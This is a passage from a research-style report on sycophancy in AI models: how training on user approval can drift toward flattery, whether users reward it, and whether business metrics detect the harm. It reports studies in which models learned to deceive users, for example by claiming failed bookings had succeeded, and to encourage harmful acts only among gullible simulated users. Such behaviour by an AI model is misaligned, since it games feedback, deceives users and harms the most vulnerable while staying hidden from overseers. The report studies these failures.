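Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled from a low level, and Llama's fell while its posts became more popular. El and Zou also used a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar attributes instead of biographies. With this audience, misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly, so some of the harms depended on how the researchers described the audience.

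El and Zou also asked real people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the result with simulated shoppers. So the persuasive gain carried over to humans, at least for sales. It is unclear whether training on human choices would also make a model dishonest, because El and Zou did not test this. They acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. For example, a shopper who receives a plastic case after reading that it was silicone may leave a bad review, while GPT-4o-mini, as a simulated shopper, cannot discover the lie this way because it never receives the product.

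The experiment suggests that selecting for an audience's approval can increase dishonesty that nobody requested, though it does not always do so, and the size of the effect varies widely. Because the experiment studied persuasion of strangers, it is only indirect evidence about an assistant that flatters its own user.

### Flattery aimed at a few users

Training optimizes the response to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes any information the model has about the user. If some users reward encouragement and others reward frankness, a model earns the most total reward by telling them apart. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a small model can learn to tell such users apart.

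Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model began to give it within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. The researchers then made only 2 percent of users reward encouragement and gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and continued to advise everyone else properly. In further tests, the result did not depend on telling the model that these users were gullible.

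A developer would have trouble detecting this from averages over all users. Even if the model's behaviour changed completely for 2 percent of users, the average would move by only two percentage points. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

Williams and colleagues found no reliable remedy. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in a travel-booking task the assistant still learned to deceive users. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, as it did without the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking.

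The ratings came from language models playing users, and Williams and colleagues concede that these ratings were not representative of real feedback in every setting. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. Later failures in real products, such as the extra goodbyes in Meta's test and HH's flattery, were cruder, and neither showed a model targeting susceptible users. But assistants now keep memory profiles, which could provide the cues that models got from the simulated users' backgrounds.

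### Can comparison reward candour?

Economic theory offers a counter-argument. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, model an evaluator who compares answers from two chatbots and must choose one of the chatbots. The correct answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One chatbot has the correct answer and the other has no information about it, but both try only to be chosen. The evaluator wants to choose the informed one. She has a rough idea of the answer, accurate to within a known margin, and can reject any answer outside that margin.

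If both answers fall within her margin, they are equally likely to be right, and how she breaks the tie determines how the chatbots behave. If she tosses a coin, the uninformed chatbot does best with answers near the middle of the range, which are the most likely to seem plausible to her. Hörner and Onuchic treat this as a form of sycophancy, because the chatbot gives answers she is already disposed to accept. If she instead favors the answer further from the middle, she can cancel the advantage of staying near it. The uninformed chatbot then spreads its guesses across the whole range, and the informed chatbot does best by telling the truth.

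With a margin of two-thirds, for example, she would choose the more extreme of two plausible answers between 50 and 78 percent of the time, depending on how extreme it was. She would pick the informed chatbot in 74 percent of all comparisons, and no other rule or form of debate would do better. Leaning toward less sycophantic answers doesn't make her choices any worse, because she does so only when she has no other reason to choose.

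The result holds only under the strong assumptions that exactly one chatbot is better informed, both chatbots know which one it is, and the evaluator cares only about finding it. Even then, the game has other equilibria, including one in which the answers carry no information. Hörner and Onuchic also show that the uninformed chatbot may return to safe answers if its own errors follow a smoother distribution, if the truth usually lies near the middle, or if the evaluator trusts one chatbot more from the start. The informed chatbot remains truthful in each case.

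When the restaurant owner rates a reply, she may be rewarding how it made her feel, and she can give a thumbs-up without comparing the reply with anything. She also has no reason to prefer the less agreeable of two plausible answers. A company could instruct its paid evaluators to prefer it, so the model is more relevant to professional comparisons than to thumbs ratings or retention. But if users do prefer candour when they see both answers, then by the same mathematics, training would amplify candour instead of flattery.

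## Do users reward flattery?

People who bring a personal problem to a chatbot tend to prefer one that takes their side, and they say they would use it again. On practical decisions, people seem to like a chatbot slightly less when it agrees with them more than usual. These findings come from experiments with different subjects and different comparisons, and those differences greatly affect what a company could expect to gain from a more agreeable assistant.

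### Personal conflicts

The best-known evidence that users reward flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which appeared in Science in March 2026. It reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, each with about 800 people, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's conduct or agreed with the forum users. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns.

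Participants favoured the agreeable version in all three. They rated its replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted it roughly 6 to 9 percent more. Their stated likelihood of returning with a similar question was about 13 percent higher, a difference of 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats.

The agreeable replies also made people more certain that they had been right, by 25 percent in the live chats and by 43 and 62 percent in the imagined disputes. They reduced people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 10 percent in the live chats and by 21 and 28 percent in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read the agreeable one.

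Agreement, rather than friendliness, produced these effects. One of the experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and this made no significant difference to how right people felt, how they rated the reply or whether they would return. This gives little reason to think a company could keep its users' approval by replacing agreement with a warmer manner. Participants also did not seem to notice the flattery. They often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair", and according to the 2025 preprint, they mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever chatbot they had used.

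The weakness of these experiments is that they compared flattery with disapproval. In the live chats, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rather hear the former, whether from a person or a machine. The result does not show that they would also prefer flattery to a tactful reply that asked what the other person might have felt. The paper acknowledges that it had no neutral version, and explains that participants often took "neutral" replies as mild approval.

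The agreeable chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so it was more realistic than the critical one. In effect, participants compared a typical assistant with an unusually harsh one.

### Practical decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also used a typical assistant as its baseline, but compared it with a more flattering one. The study took 30 tasks from earlier economics research, such as dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, forecasting a company's earnings and deciding how much to give a stranger. Each of 1,510 American adults completed ten. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or chatted for about three minutes with one of two chatbots before deciding. The baseline chatbot had instructions meant to imitate products such as ChatGPT.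 The other had the same instructions plus a line telling it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Every participant did some tasks under each condition, without knowing how the chatbots differed.

Even the baseline chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62 percent supported the user's leaning, and the extra line increased this to 77 percent. If such advice carries people further in the direction they already favoured, it should widen the gap between the average choices of people who started out leaning toward a high answer and those who started out leaning toward a low one. The change in that gap is

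effect on those leaning high − effect on those leaning low

After talking to the baseline chatbot, people who leaned high chose 0.113 standard deviations lower, and people who leaned low chose 0.103 higher. This narrowed the gap between them by about 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the 1.03 gap without a chat. The chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

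This is probably because an adviser who mostly takes the user's side can still mention something the user has missed. The restaurant owner's assistant might praise her plan but also point out that the lease on a second site runs for ten years, which could matter more than the praise. But with the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was almost the same as with no chat, so the added agreement cancelled nearly all of the advice's moderating effect.

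After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was on five-point scales and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. Compared with the baseline, the more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower on usefulness and 0.03 points lower on enjoyment. The share who wanted it again was 1.5 percentage points lower, where the average across all chats was 65 percent. That last difference could be due to chance, since its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about three points to no change.

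These very small penalties matter because they almost rule out a gain, at least on average and in tasks like these. By comparison, giving participants the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised usefulness by 0.18 points and demand for reuse by more than five percentage points. Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the baseline, even though it left them more certain of their choices.

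### Three weeks of advice

In both sets of experiments, participants reacted to a chatbot they had used for only minutes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a longer study, which recruited 1,400 American adults and analysed data from 1,364. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The topics involved possibly unwise conduct, so uncritical support might do some harm.

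This study had the neutral comparison that the Science experiments lacked. Because GPT-4o tended to agree even without instructions to do so, the researchers had to create it by using a second call to the model to strip validating language from its replies.

People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than people with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. The sense of being understood increased over the three weeks, and did so faster with the sycophantic chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. Other reactions stayed level or declined slightly. Overall, the sycophantic chatbot's appeal did not wear off during the three weeks.

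Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), although it spent no less time with other people. Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If people acted on the stronger pull toward the chatbot, a developer would see it in its usage figures, but it could not tell from them that people were less satisfied with their social interactions.

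The study cannot show whether flattery keeps people using a product, because the researchers paid participants and added a $10 bonus for finishing. About 84 percent of those with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between groups.

Another 500 people had short conversations with all three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and then picked the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance, and the rest chose one of the two less agreeable versions. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, an evaluator who compares two answers can reward the better-informed one, but here most people compared three styles directly and still chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the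 most useful advice.

### Coming back unpaid

Stated intentions are only a rough guide to retention. OpenAI employees say that test users of HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, came back more often, but HH differed from the other candidates in other ways too. A trial with companion chatbots came closer to measuring voluntary use, but it did not vary flattery.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, paid people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing the New York Times's word games. Of the 183 people who began, 155 finished, and 133 answered a survey four weeks later, after the payments had stopped. In the chatbot group, 14 of 65 people (22 percent) said they had continued after the study, compared with 40 of 65 (62 percent) in the word-game group. At the time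 of the survey, six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing the games.

The trial is evidence against the idea that a companion chatbot will hook almost anyone who uses it for three weeks. But it compared Replika with word games, so it cannot show whether a franker version would have kept more or fewer users. The participants also had not chosen Replika themselves. A company earns most of its revenue from people who sought out its product and liked it, and they may respond differently.

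Other trials that Guingrich and Graziano review are inconclusive. In one, 118 people had seven short conversations with a social chatbot over three weeks and liked it less as time went on. In a five-week study of 149 people, researchers encouraged some participants to use general chatbots for emotional purposes. Those participants became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them.

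Conversation logs come from people who did choose to keep talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations were also longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient or praised the user's ideas as having grand significance.

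This doesn't show that romance or praise kept people talking, because someone already attached to a chatbot is more likely both to declare love and to stay for hours. Moore and colleagues found that the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest soon after the user had done so, which suggests that users often expressed it first.

Long conversations could also produce romance, and the analysis does not exclude this. It controls for how far through the conversation each message came, and

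messages remaining = total length × share of the conversation still to come

Once that share is held fixed, the analysis in effect compares the total lengths of conversations. If romance only began after 100 messages, every romantic message would belong to a conversation longer than 100 messages, and romance would predict length even if it never led anyone to stay. The sample also contains no unharmed users for comparison. Moore and colleagues are careful to say that such topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement".

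Research has found that companion apps use emotional manipulation when users try to end a conversation. Making people feel guilty about leaving could lengthen sessions without making the app better liked.

### Why the results differ

The experiments on preference look less contradictory when the versions they compared are set side by side.

| Source | Subject | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Preference |
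|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Conflicts with other people | Condemned the user's conduct | Endorsed users about as often as commercial models do | More agreeable: stated return up about 13% |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Personal advice | Neutral, or challenging | Told to agree with and support the user | More agreeable: 54.6% chose it out of three |
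| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decision tasks | Typical of commercial models | Told to build the user's confidence in a leaning | Less agreeable, slightly: reuse 1.5 points higher |

Participants in the Science experiments used chatbots no more flattering than a typical one, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's used chatbots at least as flattering as a typical one. People might therefore prefer a typical assistant to both a harshly critical one and a more flattering one.

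The comparison with a critical chatbot may also have made flattery look more damaging in the Science experiments. The researchers who ran the three-week study tested 1,099 other people on conflict scenarios, comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from feeling right or being willing to apologise, so the results do not contradict each other. But some of the difference in the Science experiments may have come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite, rather than the sycophantic one making them less contrite.

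The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister has a self-image to protect, and no later event will prove the chatbot wrong, whereas someone forecasting a company's earnings gets a bonus for accuracy. Moral content alone does not seem to explain the difference, because Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot moderated choices about as much in moral tasks as in others. But their moral tasks asked people how to treat a stranger, not whether they had already treated a friend badly. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may be more powerful where a person's identity or ego is involved.

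The studies measured preference differently, but that alone cannot explain why their results differed. Participants in the Science experiments reported what they intended to do, while Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants a choice that could take effect. Real choices normally deserve more weight than stated intentions, but the consequences here were slight because Conlon and Schwardmann carried out the choice for only 1 percent of participants, and it affected only a chat of a few minutes. More importantly, their participants' ratings of usefulness and enjoyment, which had no consequences, moved in the same direction as the choices.

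Length of use doesn't explain the difference in results either, since the three-week study found a preference for agreement, as the short conflict experiments had. The remaining possible explanations are the level of flattery and the subject, but the studies that differed in one also differed in the other. None of these experiments offered people both a typical assistant and a more flattering one for discussing their own quarrels.

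### How much validation users want

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. On this view, approval rises as a chatbot becomes less critical, then falls once its agreement becomes excessive. The idea fits all three results in the table and would help explain why the public mocked HH.

The evidence that flattery raises users' approval is good, at least in personal conversations. The evidence that approval falls when flattery becomes excessive is thin, because it rests on penalties of a few hundredths of a point in tasks where few people had much pride at stake. People may instead want nearly unlimited support in personal matters and have little use for it when forecasting earnings. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep to one subject, such as users' own conflicts, and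 offer several levels of validation from blunt to lavish. They would also need to vary praise separately from agreement, because people may tire of compliments sooner than they tire of hearing that they are right. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust.

Released models provide a partial check, because if more flattery always attracted more users, successive models should have become more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models from eight companies and rated the replies. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, but about 65 percent were less sycophantic than the study's baseline chatbot, and none matched its more sycophantic one. They found no clear trend over time. A slight increase since 2024 could be due to chance, and at that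 rate models would take about ten years to become as flattering as the more sycophantic chatbot.

This eases concern about a race toward ever more flattery, but the test was narrow. It covered only the first reply in decision tasks, so it would have missed flattery that builds up over a conversation or depends on what an assistant remembers about a user. About a quarter of the scores came from replies with no recognisable argument on either side, which Conlon and Schwardmann counted as balanced. This would tend to make models look more alike. Comparing models by release date could also easily miss an update that lasted only days, as HH did.

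The level of flattery could be harmful even if the trend is flat. For the Science paper, researchers tested 11 models on everyday requests for advice and found that they endorsed the user's actions 48 percent more often than human advisers did. On forum posts where people had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. If approval peaks near this level, companies have little reason to raise or lower it.

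Near the peak of a smooth approval curve, making an assistant slightly less validating barely reduces users' approval. Suppose a company's assistant sits at the peak, and the approval lost grows with the square of the distance from it. Moving a quarter of the way toward a neutral assistant would then lose one-sixteenth as much approval as going the whole way. If the harm falls in proportion to the distance, the same step would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, a company has only a weak commercial reason to resist a modest correction and a much stronger one to resist making its assistant neutral.

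However, the curve may not be symmetrical. In the live conflict chats, the critical chatbot lost 0.46 points on a seven-point quality scale, while in the decision tasks the more flattering one lost 0.07 points on a five-point usefulness scale. The experiments differ too much to compare exactly, and condemning someone is a bigger change than adding a line of encouragement. But a product manager who saw these results and didn't know where the peak was would find it safer to err toward agreement.

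An average peak also hides differences between people. More than half, but not all, of the people offered three chatbots chose the sycophantic one. A company with one assistant for everyone has to worry about annoying users who dislike flattery, and their complaints also protect the users who enjoy it. An assistant that learned which users reward agreement, as Williams and colleagues' model did with simulated users, would weaken that protection, because the users most likely to complain would no longer see the flattery.

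## How often would the harm show up in business metrics?

Researchers have measured signs of distress, dependence and distorted belief among people who use ChatGPT and Claude. None of the studies described here estimates how often such harm would also change the metrics a company uses to judge an update. The frequency depends on the type of harm, and the table shows how each type would probably affect four common metrics. These entries are inferred from the evidence, not measured.

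| Type of harm | Ratings | Retention | Complaints | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and severe | Average barely moves | Barely moves, and some affected users come back more | Few, but serious | Steady until publicity or lawsuits |
| Slow to appear | Rise during the test | Rises at first, may fall months later | Late, and hard to tie to one update | May fall late |
| Experienced as satisfaction | Rise | Rises | Few | Steady or rising |
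| Borne by third parties | Depend on the user's experience | Depends on the user's experience | Few, because the person harmed may not be a customer | Steady |
| Annoying to users | Fall, sometimes after a delay | Falls if people leave | Many | Falls if people leave |

### Rare and severe harm

The best-known figures on rare harm come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on 800 million weekly users, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted these shares into 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million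 in each of the other two.

These estimates include people whose problems had nothing to do with ChatGPT. OpenAI also warns that its detection system flags some people who are well, as tests for rare conditions tend to do. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. Later figures may not be comparable because the company keeps refining its definitions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI drew its sample after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, so the figures do not measure how common these signs were when HH or GG was the default. Mental health professionals told them that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because some studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking, though that range describes how many people might be susceptible, not how many a chatbot has harmed.

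An illustrative calculation shows how easily an A/B test could miss a rise in such signs. Suppose an update increases the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.10 percent, and also increases retention from 50 to 51 percent. Only the 0.07 percent comes from real data. The company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change (the test's power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (its significance level). The number of users it needs in each group is roughly

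n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after, and 7.85 follows from the two chosen error rates.

| Change to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Retention rises from 50% to 51% | 39,000 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania rise from 0.07% to 0.10% | 148,000 |
| The same rise, with an imperfect classifier | 458,000 |
| Retention falls from 50% to 49.97% | 44 million |

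With 50,000 users in each group, the company would expect about 500 more returning users with the new version and would detect that gain 89 percent of the time. It would also expect 50 people with signs of psychosis or mania instead of 35, but would detect that rise only 37 percent of the time, even if someone were classifying conversations for distress. A mid-sized test would therefore probably detect the 2 percent rise in retention but miss the 43 percent rise in distress.

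The third row of the table is for a classifier that misses one affected user in five and wrongly flags one unaffected user in a thousand. The false alarms would outnumber the real cases, so the test would have to be about three times as large.

The last row shows how well retention would reveal the harm. Even if the harm caused all 15 extra people to leave, retention would fall by only 0.03 percentage points. Many of them might not leave. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who kept using ChatGPT for many hours every day while their lives fell apart.

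OpenAI has enough users for the larger tests. Two groups of 148,000 would be less than 0.04 percent of its weekly users. The assumed rise would affect another 240,000 people a week. In April 2025, the obstacle was that the company was not yet searching conversations for distress. A developer with a million weekly users would need to enrol almost 30 percent of them in the same test.

Complaints are no more reliable for detecting harm this rare. The strange emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025 came from people who were thrilled with ChatGPT, so a count of complaints would have missed them. Of the nearly 50 people whose crises the New York Times uncovered, nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters found these cases through their own inquiries, so the cases can't be used to calculate a rate, and the true number could be much higher. But even 5,000 cases would be about six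 in every million weekly users. Publicity and lawsuits over such cases can still cost a company a great deal, and an A/B test does not predict those costs.

### Harm that users enjoy

Rare harm has little effect on an average metric, and harm that users enjoy can raise it. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval where Claude might distort a user's picture of reality and where people let it make moral judgements ("am I wrong?") or personal decisions for them.

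Some of these conversations contained signs that harm had occurred. Users who had adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement still gave more thumbs-up than average. Those who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, gave far fewer. This suggests that ratings reflect harm only when the user recognises it. However, the researchers identified the second group partly by their expressions of regret, so the low ratings are not surprising.

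An automated reward signal may not correct for harms that users miss. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgement or confirm a doubtful belief, and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected among the answers using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger selection barely changed how common the problematic answers were. The prompts were artificial, but the result suggests that a developer could have a general reward model for good behaviour and still get little warning of the harm.

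A product's heaviest users can look like its greatest successes. The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study of psychological harm exchanged an average of more than 20,000 messages with chatbots, and more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy. The study shows that extreme engagement and serious harm can occur together, but its sample is too small and self-selected to show how often heavy users are harmed.

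### Harm that comes late

The restaurant owner may need a year to learn that her second branch cannot pay its rent, and her assistant will have been through several updates by then. If she cancels her subscription because money is short, the company will record a lost customer without learning that the assistant's advice contributed.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the assistant says the other person is probably just busy. The answer is harmless once, but over several weeks it may keep the user from facing the situation. This harm would not be reflected in the rating of any single reply, because it comes from the repetition.

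Dependence on the assistant could also build slowly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 981-person study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to one of three types of conversation. Participants used it for 5.3 minutes a day on average, though one averaged almost 28. Those who spent more time with it ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and more prone to compulsive use, and they socialised less. This pattern held after the researchers accounted for earlier scores.

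Participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have chatted longer because they were becoming lonelier for other reasons. The study also had no group without a chatbot. It therefore can't show that heavy use harmed anyone. It does show that time spent is a poor measure of how well an assistant serves people, because the participants who fared worst would have looked like the most successful cases if judged by usage.

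The study's random assignments also didn't show a simple link between engagement and harm. People given an emotionally expressive voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. But among people who spent the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text. This comparison does not show the voice's overall effect, because it holds time constant and the voice increased the time people spent.

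### Harm to other people

An assistant that sides with its user in a quarrel may harm someone who never sees the conversation. In Sharma and colleagues' data, potentially distorted beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and motives. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. Some of those partners may well have been abusive, and the transcripts contain only the user's side. But when the assistant is wrong, the user may still feel supported and give the conversation a thumbs-up, and the partner can't rate it.

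Similarly, in the experiments on flattery and personal conflicts, people who read an agreeable reply were less willing to apologise but preferred the chatbot. A company that compared only ratings would see the preference but not the reduced willingness to apologise. Even if the other person in the quarrel also used the assistant, the company would record only how satisfied they were with their own conversation. Anderson and colleagues note that developers' metrics focus on individual users, and that developers usually leave wider social effects for later audits, if they examine them at all.

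### Harm that annoys

Business metrics detect harm best when it annoys users, but a short test can miss even that. HH won its A/B test, then attracted ridicule within days of its full release. Similarly, an earlier change in online advertising looked profitable until users had time to react.

In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), a paper from Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang warn that the effect of a change during an experiment does not always predict its effect once users have adapted. They studied "ads blindness", in which people become less likely to interact with the ads on Google's results page (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, 2015). According to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the work, showing more ads raised revenue at first but lowered the ads' average quality, so people gradually looked at and clicked on them less. Longer experiments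 found that showing fewer ads reduced revenue in the short term but increased it in the long term. Google then halved the number of ads it showed on mobile devices.

Google could learn this from its own revenue because it sold the clicks of the same users it annoyed. If people similarly tired of an assistant's praise, a longer test might be enough to show that correcting it would be profitable. But if users keep enjoying the flattery, the test would only show that they like it. A company that followed only these metrics would tend to remove the flattery that annoys users and keep the kind they enjoy, which may be more harmful.

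### What would reveal the harm

A long-term holdout is a randomly chosen group of users from whom a company withholds its changes so that it can later measure the combined effect of those changes. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook keeps such a group, which allowed researchers to study the effects of ads over nine years.

Holdouts are particularly useful for detecting gradual drift. Suppose that five updates raise the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.10 percent in equal steps. Detecting the first increase alone would take about 3.2 million users in each group, but comparing the fifth version with a holdout that received none of the updates would take about 148,000 per group.

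A holdout could also help explain ambiguous trends. Among Claude conversations that users rated, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for the harms they studied became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Much of the rise came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have behaved differently, people may have begun to confide more in Claude, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Keeping a random group of users on the older models would have helped separate these explanations.

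Users kept on an old assistant also miss better coding and newer safety fixes, so the comparison would mix the effects of flattery with those of everything else that changed. A company could avoid much of this by using one model throughout and giving the groups different instructions about how readily to agree with users. If it switched both groups to the same version at the end, any remaining difference in their wellbeing or habits would come from their earlier experience. But however long the holdout runs, the company won't detect a harm it doesn't measure, and if it compares only retention, a flattering assistant may look better every month.

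Delayed ratings address part of that problem. Anderson and colleagues propose asking consenting users days or weeks later whether they regret a decision or have made progress toward a goal. This would suit cases like the regretted messages in Sharma and colleagues' study, where people recognised the mistake soon after sending them. It would work less well for false beliefs, because most users who had acted on a belief Claude encouraged still held it and would presumably have rated the advice highly a month later. People in crisis may also be among the least likely to answer.

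Wellbeing surveys do not require users to connect their situation to the chatbot. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and Fang and colleagues used similar ones to measure loneliness and dependence. The main difficulty is again that unaffected users dilute the average effect. In the three-week study of personal advice, the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction with social interactions by about a fifth of a standard deviation. An experiment needs only about 400 people in each group to detect an effect of that size. If one user in ten sought such advice and the others were unaffected, the average effect would be ten times smaller and the survey would need about 39,000 people in each group.

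That is a strong reason to look separately at the people most exposed to the harm. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. They conclude that researchers should study specific groups of users as well as the whole platform. They also surveyed 4,076 people and found only small differences between the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode and a random sample of its users. The heavy users were somewhat more likely to see ChatGPT as a friend and to be distressed when its voice or personality changed. Because people chose whether to respond, the survey may have missed those in most difficulty.

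A company can also limit a test to conversations about one subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software, which made up roughly 40 percent of the total. To detect an update that raised the rate in relationship conversations from 8 to 10 percent, a test would need only about 3,200 of them in each group, each from a different user. The test can be this small because it counts milder warning signs as well as severe ones, and neither kind proves that anyone came to harm. The classifier is also rough. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

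Whichever users the company chooses, it should identify them from their behaviour before the test. If it instead compares the heaviest users in each group at the end, it could miss harm to people who were already vulnerable, because the new version may have drawn contented people into heavy use and raised the average wellbeing of heavy users.

For the rarest harms, and for harm to third parties, testing the assistant directly is often easier than waiting for people to be harmed. OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation included more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. OpenAI judged that its updated GPT-5 responded properly 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the August version. A few dozen conversations would have been enough to detect a difference that large. These scores depend on OpenAI's definition of a proper response, and the clinicians it consulted agreed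 only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating the same scenarios after every major update to check whether the assistant has become more willing to endorse what users tell it. Such tests do not show how many people an update has harmed, but a developer can run them before deciding whether to release it.

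## What does it cost a company to correct the drift?

A company that has measured harmful flattery in its assistant still has to decide whether removing it is worth the money. If it cares only about profit, it will leave the drift in place for another year when

R + C > D + T + G + L

R is the extra revenue the drift brings in that year, and C is the cost of correcting it. The right-hand side adds up the losses the company expects if it does nothing: D from departing users, T from lost trust, G from regulation and L from legal liability. Each loss is multiplied by its probability, so a 2 percent chance of a $120 million penalty counts as $2.4 million. The sum includes only losses that a correction would prevent, so it leaves out a lawsuit over last year's conversations, which will go ahead either way.

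| Term | What it includes | What a product team can probably see |
|---|---|---|
| R, extra revenue | Subscriptions and use that the drift attracts | Ratings and return visits, within days |
| C, cost of correction | Engineering, abilities lost with the old model, users who quit in protest | Engineering time and lower test ratings, but no protest until the change |
| D, departures | Users whom the flattery annoys or harms | Cancellations, but seldom the reason |
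| T, lost trust | Sales lost to a poor reputation | Little until customers or the press complain |
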